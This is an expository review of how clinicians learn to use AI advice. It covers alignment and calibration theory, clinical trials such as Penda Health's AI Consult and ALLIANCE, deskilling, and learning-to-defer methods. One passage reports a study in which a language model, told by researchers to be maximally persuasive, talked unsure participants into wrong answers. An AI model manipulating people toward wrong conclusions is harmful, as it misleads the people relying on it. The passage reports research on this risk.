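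Such a plan suits a system that the maker retrains once a year and checks against a fixed test. It fits Modiste less well, because Modiste changes after every case and would differ for every doctor, so nobody could test each version before use. A maker could instead try to specify what stays fixed: the learning algorithm, the permitted forms of support, the share of random choices and the results that would make the system stop. The FDA would then have to judge whether every rule the algorithm could learn within those limits is safe enough, including bad ones it might try early on.

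## How the person learns to use the advice

Modiste and similar systems learn what to show each person. A doctor whose hospital installs a finished program has to learn from experience when its output should change her mind. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* studies this problem with the program held fixed. If the program kept learning too, this would again be Bordt and von Luxburg's two-player game.

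### The doctor's learning problem

The model covers decisions with two options and two possible outcomes. Suppose a patient may have a bacterial infection, and the doctor has to decide whether to start antibiotics. Before she looks at the machine's output, her confidence $h$ that he is infected is at one of a few levels, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". The machine then shows its confidence $b$, a number between 0 and 1. She decides, and some days later a laboratory culture shows whether he was infected. From that result she can work out how either decision would have turned out, so she has full feedback.

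She has to learn the best decision for every combination of her own confidence $h$ and the machine's confidence $b$. If $h$ has five levels and $b$ has 100 possible values, there are 500 combinations, and after 10,000 patients she has seen each one 20 times on average. An infection rate estimated from 20 patients has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. If the true rate is near the point where treatment becomes worthwhile, she will often still choose wrongly.

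In the worst case, one combination reveals nothing about the others. The paper proves that for every method of learning there is then a problem with regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{B}|\,T},$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ are the numbers of confidence levels for the person and the machine, and $T$ is the number of cases. In the example this is about 2,240, leaving out a constant factor.

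### One threshold for each level of confidence

Real combinations are rarely so unrelated. If infection is common among patients to whom the machine gives 60%, it is probably at least as common among those to whom it gives 70%. The machine's confidence is aligned with the doctor's if the chance of infection never falls as either of them becomes more confident. Formally, whenever $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$,

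$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b').$$

To see how this simplifies her task, let $u(a,y)$ be the value of decision $a$ when the outcome is $y$, with 1 standing for "treat" and "infected". If the chance of infection is $p$, treating is worth $p\,u(1,1) + (1-p)\,u(1,0)$ on average, and not treating is worth $p\,u(0,1) + (1-p)\,u(0,0)$. Treating is better when

$$p > \frac{u(0,0)-u(1,0)}{[u(0,0)-u(1,0)] + [u(1,1)-u(0,1)]}.$$

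The numerator is the loss from treating a healthy patient, and the second bracket in the denominator is the loss from missing an infected one. If these losses are 25 and 100 points, she should treat whenever the chance of infection is above 25/125, or 20%.

That 20% applies to the true chance, which she doesn't know, not to the machine's number. But under alignment, among patients at one level of her own confidence, the true chance can only rise with the machine's number, so it crosses 20% at most once. She therefore needs to learn only one threshold $b^*(h)$ for each of her five confidence levels, instead of 500 separate decisions. For example, she might treat when the machine's number is above 10% if she already suspects an infection, but only when it is above 60% if she thinks one is unlikely.

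The paper's algorithm learns them as follows:

1. Note the doctor's confidence $h$ and the machine's confidence $b$ for the new patient.
2. Take all earlier patients at the same level $h$. For every possible threshold, calculate how well she would have done by treating only those above it.
3. Pick the threshold with the best record.
4. Treat the new patient if $b$ is above it.
5. When the culture comes back, add the result to the record.

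Suppose she was unsure about six earlier patients, to whom the machine gave 10%, 25%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 90%, and that those given 40%, 70% and 90% were infected. Treating only the patients above 25% would have led to one unnecessary treatment and lost 25 points. A threshold of 55% would have missed one infection and lost 100 points, and every other threshold would have lost at least 50. So she uses 25%. If the machine gives the next such patient 30%, she treats him, although it has never reported 30% for a patient like this before. She never has to experiment, because she can use each culture result to score every threshold for patients she is unsure about.

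Under alignment, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,T\log T},$$

or about 680 in the example, again without constants. The two figures can't predict how much faster a particular doctor would learn. But because the 2,240 comes from a lower bound, they do show that learning without alignment is harder in the worst case once the machine's scale is fine enough. With a coarse scale the advantage disappears. If the machine reports only "low", "medium" or "high", the first formula gives about 390, which is less than 680.

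For a person with few levels of confidence, the paper also states a bound of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$, which doesn't depend on the number of levels, $|\mathcal{H}|$. However, its proof leaves in a factor of $|\mathcal{H}|^{1/4}$, which is about 1.5 for five levels.

### How a calibrated machine can mislead

Developers usually aim for calibration instead. A machine is calibrated if, of all the patients it gives a 60% chance of infection, 60% turn out to be infected. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that calibration isn't enough. An invented ward of 1,000 surgical patients illustrates why.

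| | Machine reports 20% | Machine reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts an infection | 400 patients, 5% infected | 300 patients, 80% infected |
| Doctor suspects an infection | 100 patients, 80% infected | 200 patients, 30% infected |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 500 patients in the first column are infected and 300 of the 500 in the second. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because 47% of the patients she suspects are infected, compared with 37% of the others. But when she suspects an infection and the machine's estimate is also high, the reason is usually a fever, which is in the record and obvious at the bedside, and which often has a harmless cause after surgery. When only the machine's estimate is high, the reason is a pattern in the blood tests, and when only the doctor suspects an infection, it is because she has looked at the wound.

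If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to treat when exactly one of the doctor and the machine is suspicious, which gives 840 correct decisions. A doctor who takes higher confidence as a stronger reason to treat will never find this rule, because it requires treating a patient she suspects when the machine reports 20% but not when it reports 60%. If she keeps that habit, her best rule is to treat whenever at least one of them is suspicious, which gives 760 correct decisions.

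Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases exist even if the machine's number is exactly the true chance given everything in its data, so a better model of the patient's record wouldn't solve the problem. Neither would the threshold algorithm. On this ward, a doctor using it would end up treating only the patients for whom the machine's number is high but she is doubtful. That gives 780 correct decisions, and seeing more patients would not recover the other 60.

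Calibration isn't necessary for learning, either. Suppose a machine reports 95% whenever the true chance is 80% and exaggerates its other figures in the same way, but keeps them in the right order. It is badly calibrated, but a doctor who gets feedback loses nothing, because she learns to set her thresholds higher.

One way to get both properties is to calibrate the machine separately at each level of the doctor's confidence, a form of what computer scientists call multicalibration. On the ward, the machine would then report the rates in the table's four cells, and she could treat whenever the number was above 50% and get all 840 right. However, she would have to state her confidence in every case before seeing the output. With five equally common confidence levels, ten values for the machine at each, and no violation of alignment larger than ten percentage points, the guarantee also requires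 about 170,000 past cases, ignoring constants. That is a worst-case figure, but even a tenth of it would be more cases than the doctor could hope to save by learning faster.

### Tests on recorded decisions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, deliberately varied alignment in a card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red, and stated how confident they were. The participant then saw the AI's estimate, could revise the guess, and was shown the card.

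All three groups had the same AI, which was calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment through their choice of the 21 cards. In one group, these cards tended to include too few reds when the pile was redder than the AI's estimate implied and too many when it was less red. The largest violation of alignment was 20 percentage points in this group and 10 and 6 points in the other two. The AI's measured calibration error was lowest in the badly aligned group, but participants whose first guess was the less likely colour switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups.

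That difference is hard to interpret because the groups also saw different cards. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because its cards were biased in the same way as the badly aligned group's. For this group, the researchers had recalibrated the AI for each level of participants' confidence, using data from 302 of the 703 people. This reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12, and participants chose the better colour only about two percentage points more often. The researchers suggest that a more thorough correction might help more, but they haven't shown this.

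The other dataset, Human-AI Interactions, comes from an earlier study by different researchers. The part used here has 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks: dating a painting, spotting sarcasm, recognising a city from a photograph, and judging from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) found that people moved further towards "yes" the more confident the AI was, whether or not that was the right response. People did better with the AI than alone on all four tasks, but they beat the AI by itself only on the city task, where alignment was best. With only four tasks, something else about the city task could explain this.

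The 2026 paper replays both datasets through learning algorithms. It compares the threshold method and two older methods that also rely on the order of the machine's confidence with a simple learner that treats every combination separately. The first three methods had lower regret than the simple learner in all four card-game groups and on three of the four tasks, although alignment was never perfect. These methods need only one part of alignment, which is that the chance of the outcome rises with the machine's confidence at each level of the person's confidence. This was roughly true almost everywhere, including in the badly aligned card group.

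It was not true of the census task, where the largest violation was 67 percentage points and the three methods failed to learn the best policy. A rule made of thresholds can't represent a pattern that rises and then falls, even with more data. The 2023 paper shows that if a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the best rule that trusts higher confidence more loses at most 2.5 times the largest violation. This guarantee is weak, because even for the best-aligned card group, with a violation of 6 points, it allows 15 extra mistakes per 100 decisions.

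These results support the claim that a learner who assumes the machine is orderly learns faster when the machine is roughly orderly. That is narrower than the claim that alignment speeds up learning, which the paper says the results strongly support. The learner in the replays was an algorithm rather than a person. To learn from a card-game group, it used about 2,000 rounds pooled from some 80 to 90 people, none of whom had played more than 24.

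### Where the model departs from a hospital

The ideal learner remembers every patient at each level of confidence and rescores every threshold after each result. As with P2-EXP4, no doctor could do this in her head, although software could keep the record for her. Her levels of confidence are also fixed in the model, but in practice "fairly sure" may mean something different after a year on the ward, or after a year of relying on the machine if her own skill has declined. Whenever the maker updates the program, the thresholds she has learned may immediately become wrong.

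Missing outcomes are a more serious problem. A culture shows whether a patient was infected even if nobody treated him, but no test shows whether a patient who didn't have an operation would have benefited from it. The doctor then learns only from the patients she operates on. If her threshold for operating is too low, she sees that some of them don't benefit and raises it, but if it is too high, she doesn't get the evidence she needs to lower it, because the patients who would have provided it never have the operation.

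After a few unlucky operations, a surgeon may set too high a threshold for operating and keep it for the rest of her career, unless she sometimes operates against her own judgement. A ward makes the same mistake if it tries a new drug once, sees it fail and never uses it again. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* notes that its lower bound extends easily to such cases, but leaves open whether alignment still speeds up learning.

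### How people learn from repeated advice

People can learn to correct for a machine's confidence if they see right away whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour among moving dots. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each judgement whether it had been right.

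| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Reversal mattered a lot, but overconfidence and underconfidence hardly mattered in the end, which fits the theory because neither changes the order of the numbers. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in the reversal group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

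Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the AI's stated confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = \beta + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $\beta$ is general trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the surprise, which is 1 if the AI was right or 0 if it was wrong, minus $v$. The change in $w$ is also multiplied by the last term in the equation, so a confident error changes it most. On average, people started with $\beta = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, so they believed an AI reporting 90% was right 89% of the time. If the AI is then wrong and the learning rate is 0.1 (an invented value), $\beta$ falls to 0.51 and $w$ to 0.49, and they now believe such a report is right 83% of the time.

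With reversed confidence, successful learners ended with a $w$ of about −2.2. The others ended near zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to read it backwards. The surgical ward would be even harder, because the doctor would have to read the machine backwards only for patients she herself suspects. The dots were also very easy in one respect, since someone who read the AI's confidence perfectly could have been right 97% of the time, and few medical signals are that clear.

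Without prompt feedback, people seem to learn very little about whether an adviser is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

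Even feedback didn't always protect unsure people from bad advice. In the first experiment, 123 students had four conversations with feedback and then a fifth about a question on which they had little confidence. A model that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of the students who had it. They had noticed its errors, since they rated their model as wrong far more often than students with a reliable model did. Each question had only two possible answers, so they could have done as well as with a model that was always right by choosing the opposite of what theirs advised.

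This is an extreme test because the researchers had told the model, an older one called GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible. Four conversations are also a short record. A risk score comes without arguments, and in a later experiment the model's conversations were much more persuasive than a plain statement of the answer. But more hospital software now includes a chatbot that can argue for its suggestions, and the students were easiest to persuade when their confidence was low, which is also when a doctor most needs advice.

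A hospital could easily supply some of the missing feedback by sending the doctor her first judgement, the machine's confidence and the result for each patient whose outcome becomes known. Single cases arriving weeks late are easy to dismiss, so she would probably learn more from a running count. It might show, for example, that of the last 40 patients she thought unlikely to be infected but the machine put above 60%, 12 were infected. One doctor accumulates such cases slowly. Pooling them across colleagues would be faster, but it would show her when doctors in general should trust the machine, and her own "unlikely" may not mean the same as theirs.

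## What clinical studies show about advised doctors

Most experiments on selective advice used crowdworkers or simulated experts, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Researchers have since run randomised trials in which clinicians consult a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and make the final decision themselves. Three questions about these trials are easy to confuse, though their answers can differ: whether doctors do better with the advice than without it, whether advised doctors do better than the machine alone, and whether their patients fare better. On the invented ward, a doctor who always sees the advice does better than the machine alone but worse than a doctor working alone, and neither comparison measures how many patients recovered.

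### Trials with written cases

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. Raters scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their answers. Doctors given GPT-4 saw its advice only when they asked for it.

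*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, reports a trial in which the median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little or nothing from a tool that diagnosed these cases much better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts, clung to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

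The comparison with the machine alone also favors the machine, because somebody had already examined each patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them down. The doctor therefore had no information that the machine lacked.

Like doctors, people in other fields can do worse with a machine's help than the machine does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with a machine did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before the trials of doctors with language models.

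The models have improved since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that OpenAI's later model o1 correctly diagnosed 67% of 76 real emergency patients from their first notes, compared with 50–55% for doctors. That study compared the model with doctors, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better with the model's help. A stronger model probably scores higher by itself, but the GPT-4 trial suggests that doctors who use it may not make better decisions.

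Machine advice sometimes helps doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a study in which 92 physicians worked through five written cases that tested how they would manage a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those who had only resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference site.

The most recent trial of this kind, ALLIANCE, shows why a control group matters. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with help. Half used ordinary search tools, and the other half used Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search tools, so a second look with any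 help seems to account for the gain.

ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that Prof. Valmed by itself was also right in 33.3% of cases. If the errors in the doctors' first answers were independent of the machine's errors, somebody who always knew whose answer to trust would have been right about 48% of the time. The advised doctors ended with exactly the machine's score, as one would expect if they mostly adopted its answers, although the same score could have arisen in other ways. The researchers flagged over-reliance.

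The advised doctors took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Yesil Science warns of faster and more confident errors. This seems too harsh, because the doctors with search tools made about as many errors and took twice as long. The time saved is a benefit if the result holds, but RheumNow notes that the paper is a preprint without peer review.

In an earlier rheumatology trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than students with conventional resources, and more accurately than the model alone. Neither the GPT-4 diagnosis trial nor ALLIANCE found this complementarity. The students with the model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the others. Perhaps they used the extra time to test the model's suggestions, whereas ALLIANCE's doctors used the machine to finish sooner. The two trials differed in too many other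 ways to tell whether this explains their different results.

### A background checker in Kenyan clinics

Much of the evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one, see most of the patients, often with no senior colleague to ask.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe two versions of Penda's system, AI Consult. The first, used in 2024, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The second, which runs on GPT-4o, checks the notes in the background whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and returns a green, yellow or red response. A green tick means there are no concerns. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow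 bell. She must acknowledge a red pop-up but may keep her decision.

AI Consult therefore gives advice selectively. Every visit produces a signal, but the full advice interrupts the clinician only when the model rates the problem as serious. The rule depends on severity, not on an estimate of whether the advice will help that particular clinician. The green tick was a late addition. Without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming, which is a practical reason for the screen to distinguish "no concerns" from "no answer yet".

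Early in 2025, Penda switched AI Consult on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the rest it ran in "shadow mode", recording what it would have displayed without showing it. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then rated the notes from 5,666 visits, randomly sampled from nearly 40,000. In the main period, from March to mid-April, the clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

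An "error" in these rates is a low rating on a five-point scale, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on errors only moderately more often than they would by chance. The raters judged written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to complete their notes will improve the ratings even where it doesn't change the care. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

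The colours carried information. Korom and colleagues compared the last colour in each visit, including the colours that shadow mode hid, with the physicians' ratings.

| Last colour | Errors in history-taking | Errors in tests ordered | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

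The colour was clearly informative for treatment but useless for tests. Even for treatment, the physicians found an error in a third of the visits that ended in green, so a clinician who reads the tick as approval of her plan would trust it far too much.

### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

A larger question is whether patients benefited. In the first Penda study, 3.8% of patients in the advised group said in a follow-up call a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't respond to the call.

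Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report the randomised trial that followed. It ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, and its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or turned out to have a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the advised group and 94 (2.0%) in the control group.

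After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice, although the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the raw count of failures went up. The adjustment is reasonable because the raw comparison partly compares clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 advised patients and 401 others, while another supplied 90 and 585. But the benefit appears only after the adjustment, and chance could explain it.

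The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Under the original trial's planning assumptions, a trial of that size could detect a fall of about 2.5 failures per 1,000. The original trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. This result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

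The notes improved again, and an expert panel was more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes as good when the clinician had AI Consult. But the trial found no difference in the treatment of fever with antibiotics, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may prevent few failures within 14 days. Some benefits also take longer to appear. One clinical officer told WEMU that a yellow alert about a baby's heart rate led her to suspect a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Missing the defect might not have counted as a failure within 14 days.

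Earlier use of AI Consult may also have influenced the control group. The trial began in the same network four days after the first Penda rollout ended, so some control clinicians had probably worked with the tool for weeks and kept what they had learned.

Narrower tools may do better because they can target outcomes that are common among their patients or depend on speed. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, includes studies in which real-time detection of heart attacks shortened the wait for treatment, and others that reported fewer deaths among high-risk patients. But only eight of its 20 studies were live or prospective, and most involved only one hospital.

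### Ignored alerts and unopened advice

During testing, Penda's designers ran into alert fatigue, in which doctors stop looking at the advice. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required a different way of working, so the designers raised the threshold for these alerts. At one point, acknowledging an alert also triggered a new check of unfinished notes, which could produce another alert, and so on.

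Even with these faults removed, displaying the advice changed little at first. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check was still red. At the start of the rollout, this was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't. Penda then made the system faster, sent colleagues to coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how her rate compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Over the same period, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which was not statistically significant, to 13%. The study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of the faster software.

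The ranking rewards clinicians for resolving the machine's alerts whether or not the machine is right, a drawback that the "left in red" rate can't measure. In the later trial, which added no such incentives, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician whose employer ranks her by how rarely she leaves an alert unresolved has a reason to follow the unsafe or inappropriate alerts too, which makes her freedom to override alerts seem nominal.

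In that trial, clinicians followed the red alert fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of these were cases of full compliance, so the panel considered at least 521 of the 805 departures from the advice, or about two-thirds, unjustified. That counts against the hope that doctors override advice mainly because they have information the machine lacks. But the panel presumably had only the records. If a clinician skipped a test because the patient couldn't pay for it but didn't record the reason, her choice would have looked unjustified.

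Doctors may also stop using advice that is optional. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of SHAKED, an advice system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had access to the system. Reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% of cases over the study, and patients in both units stayed 4.9 hours on average.

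Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% four hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but the later hours of a shift may also be busier or bring different patients. The odds that doctors would use the system were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology, so they seem to have reserved it for cases where they expected it to be worth the effort. The study can't show whether they chose those cases well.

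Clinicians' opinions of advice are a poor guide to its value. In Penda's anonymous survey, every respondent with AI Consult said it improved the quality of their care, and ratings of their notes also showed an improvement. In ALLIANCE, doctors with Prof. Valmed rated its support more highly than the other group rated its search tools, but were no more accurate.

### What happens to the doctor's own skill

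The opposite danger is that doctors come to depend on the help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this in examinations of the bowel with a camera. Software can point out possible polyps during the examination. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

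The study covered four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then randomly assigned each examination to be done with or without it. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software. Before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

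Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause. The study's design can't establish whether it was. Later patients were selected at random for examination without the software, but patients weren't randomly divided between the periods before and after the change. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex doesn't remove, and the workload may also have differed between the periods. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial by Okumura and colleagues about a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal.

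Penda's data also suggest the opposite. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw alerts seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the system could flag them. Timing may explain the difference, since AI Consult comments on something the clinician has already written, as a teacher would, whereas colonoscopy software helps with the search itself. But Penda never switched the system off to see what its clinicians had retained, and some may have learned only to write notes that avoid a red rating.

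If doctors do lose skill, the usual way of measuring the value of advice becomes misleading. Suppose the doctor on the ward gets used to the program and her unaided accuracy falls from 85% to 79%, as large a drop as in Poland, and nothing else changes.

| Correct decisions per 1,000 | Before the loss of skill | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 850 | 790 |
| Always-shown advice | 810 | 798 |

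In a trial at the start, the advice would lead to 40 fewer correct decisions. In a trial a year later, it would lead to eight more, but patients would be worse off than under the same arrangement a year earlier, whether or not the doctor had the advice. The advice would look better only because the doctor had become worse. To detect this, a hospital would have to record how well its doctors decided before the program arrived and periodically test them without it.

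### What the trials leave untested

None of these studies evaluated an adviser that learns online which advice to give or when to show it. The closest case was Penda's first month, when staff collected complaints, watched clinicians at work and rewrote the model's instructions by hand. The randomised trial then used fixed instructions. Its results, like the earlier improvement in the notes, are evidence about a fixed program in one network of clinics and can't be used to support Modiste, UCB-AD or any other learning algorithm.

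The trials also didn't compare selective advice with always-shown advice, a comparison Noti and Chen made with crowdworkers. In Penda's data, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 32% among visits with a red alert about the diagnosis and 16% among all visits, which hints that advice helps most where the model flags the most serious problems. But the clinicians who saw the alerts had learned to avoid triggering some of them, so their remaining red visits may have been harder than those in the shadow group, or different in some other way.

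The trials show that doctors' responses to advice can be unstable. Chen and colleagues' algorithm treats adherence as a fixed number to be learned. But at Penda, clinicians' response to red alerts changed within weeks because managers intervened, and in the emergency department the use of advice varied by the hour. An algorithm that learned from Penda's clinicians in February 2025 might have estimated that red alerts had almost no effect and started to withhold them, just before coaching made them effective.

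Learning from patients' health would also be very slow. If the advice prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, a conventional test would need about 21,600 patients to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing "always show" from "never show", even if patients of the same clinician were no more alike than others. Learning which patients or clinicians benefit would take many times more patients. A learning adviser in primary care would therefore have to use a faster measure, such as experts' ratings of the notes. But in the Kenyan trial, those ratings improved without a detectable change in how patients fared.

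## Letting the system decide some cases

In the trials of advised doctors, a clinician always made the final decision, so the trials didn't test letting software decide some cases alone. On the invented ward, letting the machine decide the typical cases gave the best result, with 900 correct decisions against 890 under selective advice. But the hospital already knew how accurate the machine and the doctor were on each kind of patient. Methods for learning to defer must infer from data which cases the machine should decide.

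### The routing rule and the joint loss

The ideal rule sends each case to whoever can handle it at the lowest expected cost. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, write it for any number of possible deciders. Let $c_j$ be the cost of giving a case to decider $j$, which is the loss from a wrong decision plus a fee for consulting that decider. For a case with recorded features $x$, the router should choose

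$$r^*(x) \in \arg\min_j \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid x].$$

The ward's machine is wrong about 5% of typical patients and 35% of atypical ones, while the doctor is wrong about 15% of both. With no fees, the machine therefore gets the typical patients and the doctor gets the atypical ones. If the fee for consulting her equals a fifth of the loss from a wrong decision, it cancels her advantage on atypical patients. At any higher fee, the machine should decide every case.

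Nobody knows these expected costs beforehand, so the system has to learn them. The usual method treats handing over as one more possible answer. A program that chooses among several diagnoses gets an extra label, "doctor", and its loss on a case with correct diagnosis $y$ is

$$\ell(h(x), y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it gives a wrong diagnosis,} \\ 0 & \text{if it gives the right one,} \\ c(x,y) & \text{if it answers "doctor".} \end{cases}$$

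This is the joint loss, because it scores the program and the doctor as one system. It is hard to minimise directly, since a small change to the program usually changes no decision at all and then suddenly changes one. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute. Let $\Phi(k)$ be a standard penalty that is small when the program favours label $k$. In the form that Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, build on, the substitute for one doctor is

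$$\Phi(y) + (1 - c(x,y))\,\Phi(\text{doctor}).$$

Each training case pulls the program towards the correct diagnosis, and also towards "doctor" if the doctor got that case right. With enough data, the program learns to compare the probability of the likeliest diagnosis with the doctor's accuracy minus her fee. On the ward, this divides the cases the same way as the ideal rule.

The program and the router should learn together. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) give an example of a program too simple to be accurate on every case. If its designers train it on all cases before training the router, it may be so mediocre that the router sends everything to the more expensive human. Joint training lets the program specialise in cases it can get right.

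Standard training requires the correct answer for every past case and the decision each person made, or would have made, without help. One practical advantage over selective advice is that it requires no information about how people respond to advice, because they never see any.

The method assumes that the person will decide the remaining cases as well as before. Gao and colleagues find this reasonable because the people in their system never interact with the algorithm. But if the system took over the typical cases, a doctor who used to see equal numbers of typical and atypical patients would see only atypical ones. She might improve with practice, tire sooner, or forget what a typical patient looks like, and we can't tell which from records made before the change.

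Montreuil and colleagues also let the system choose what information the decider receives, before its contents are available. Their examples include retrieved passages and extra details of a transaction, but a machine's recommendation to a doctor would fit the same formula. The router would then compare the machine alone, the doctor alone and the doctor with advice, combining learning to defer with selective advice.

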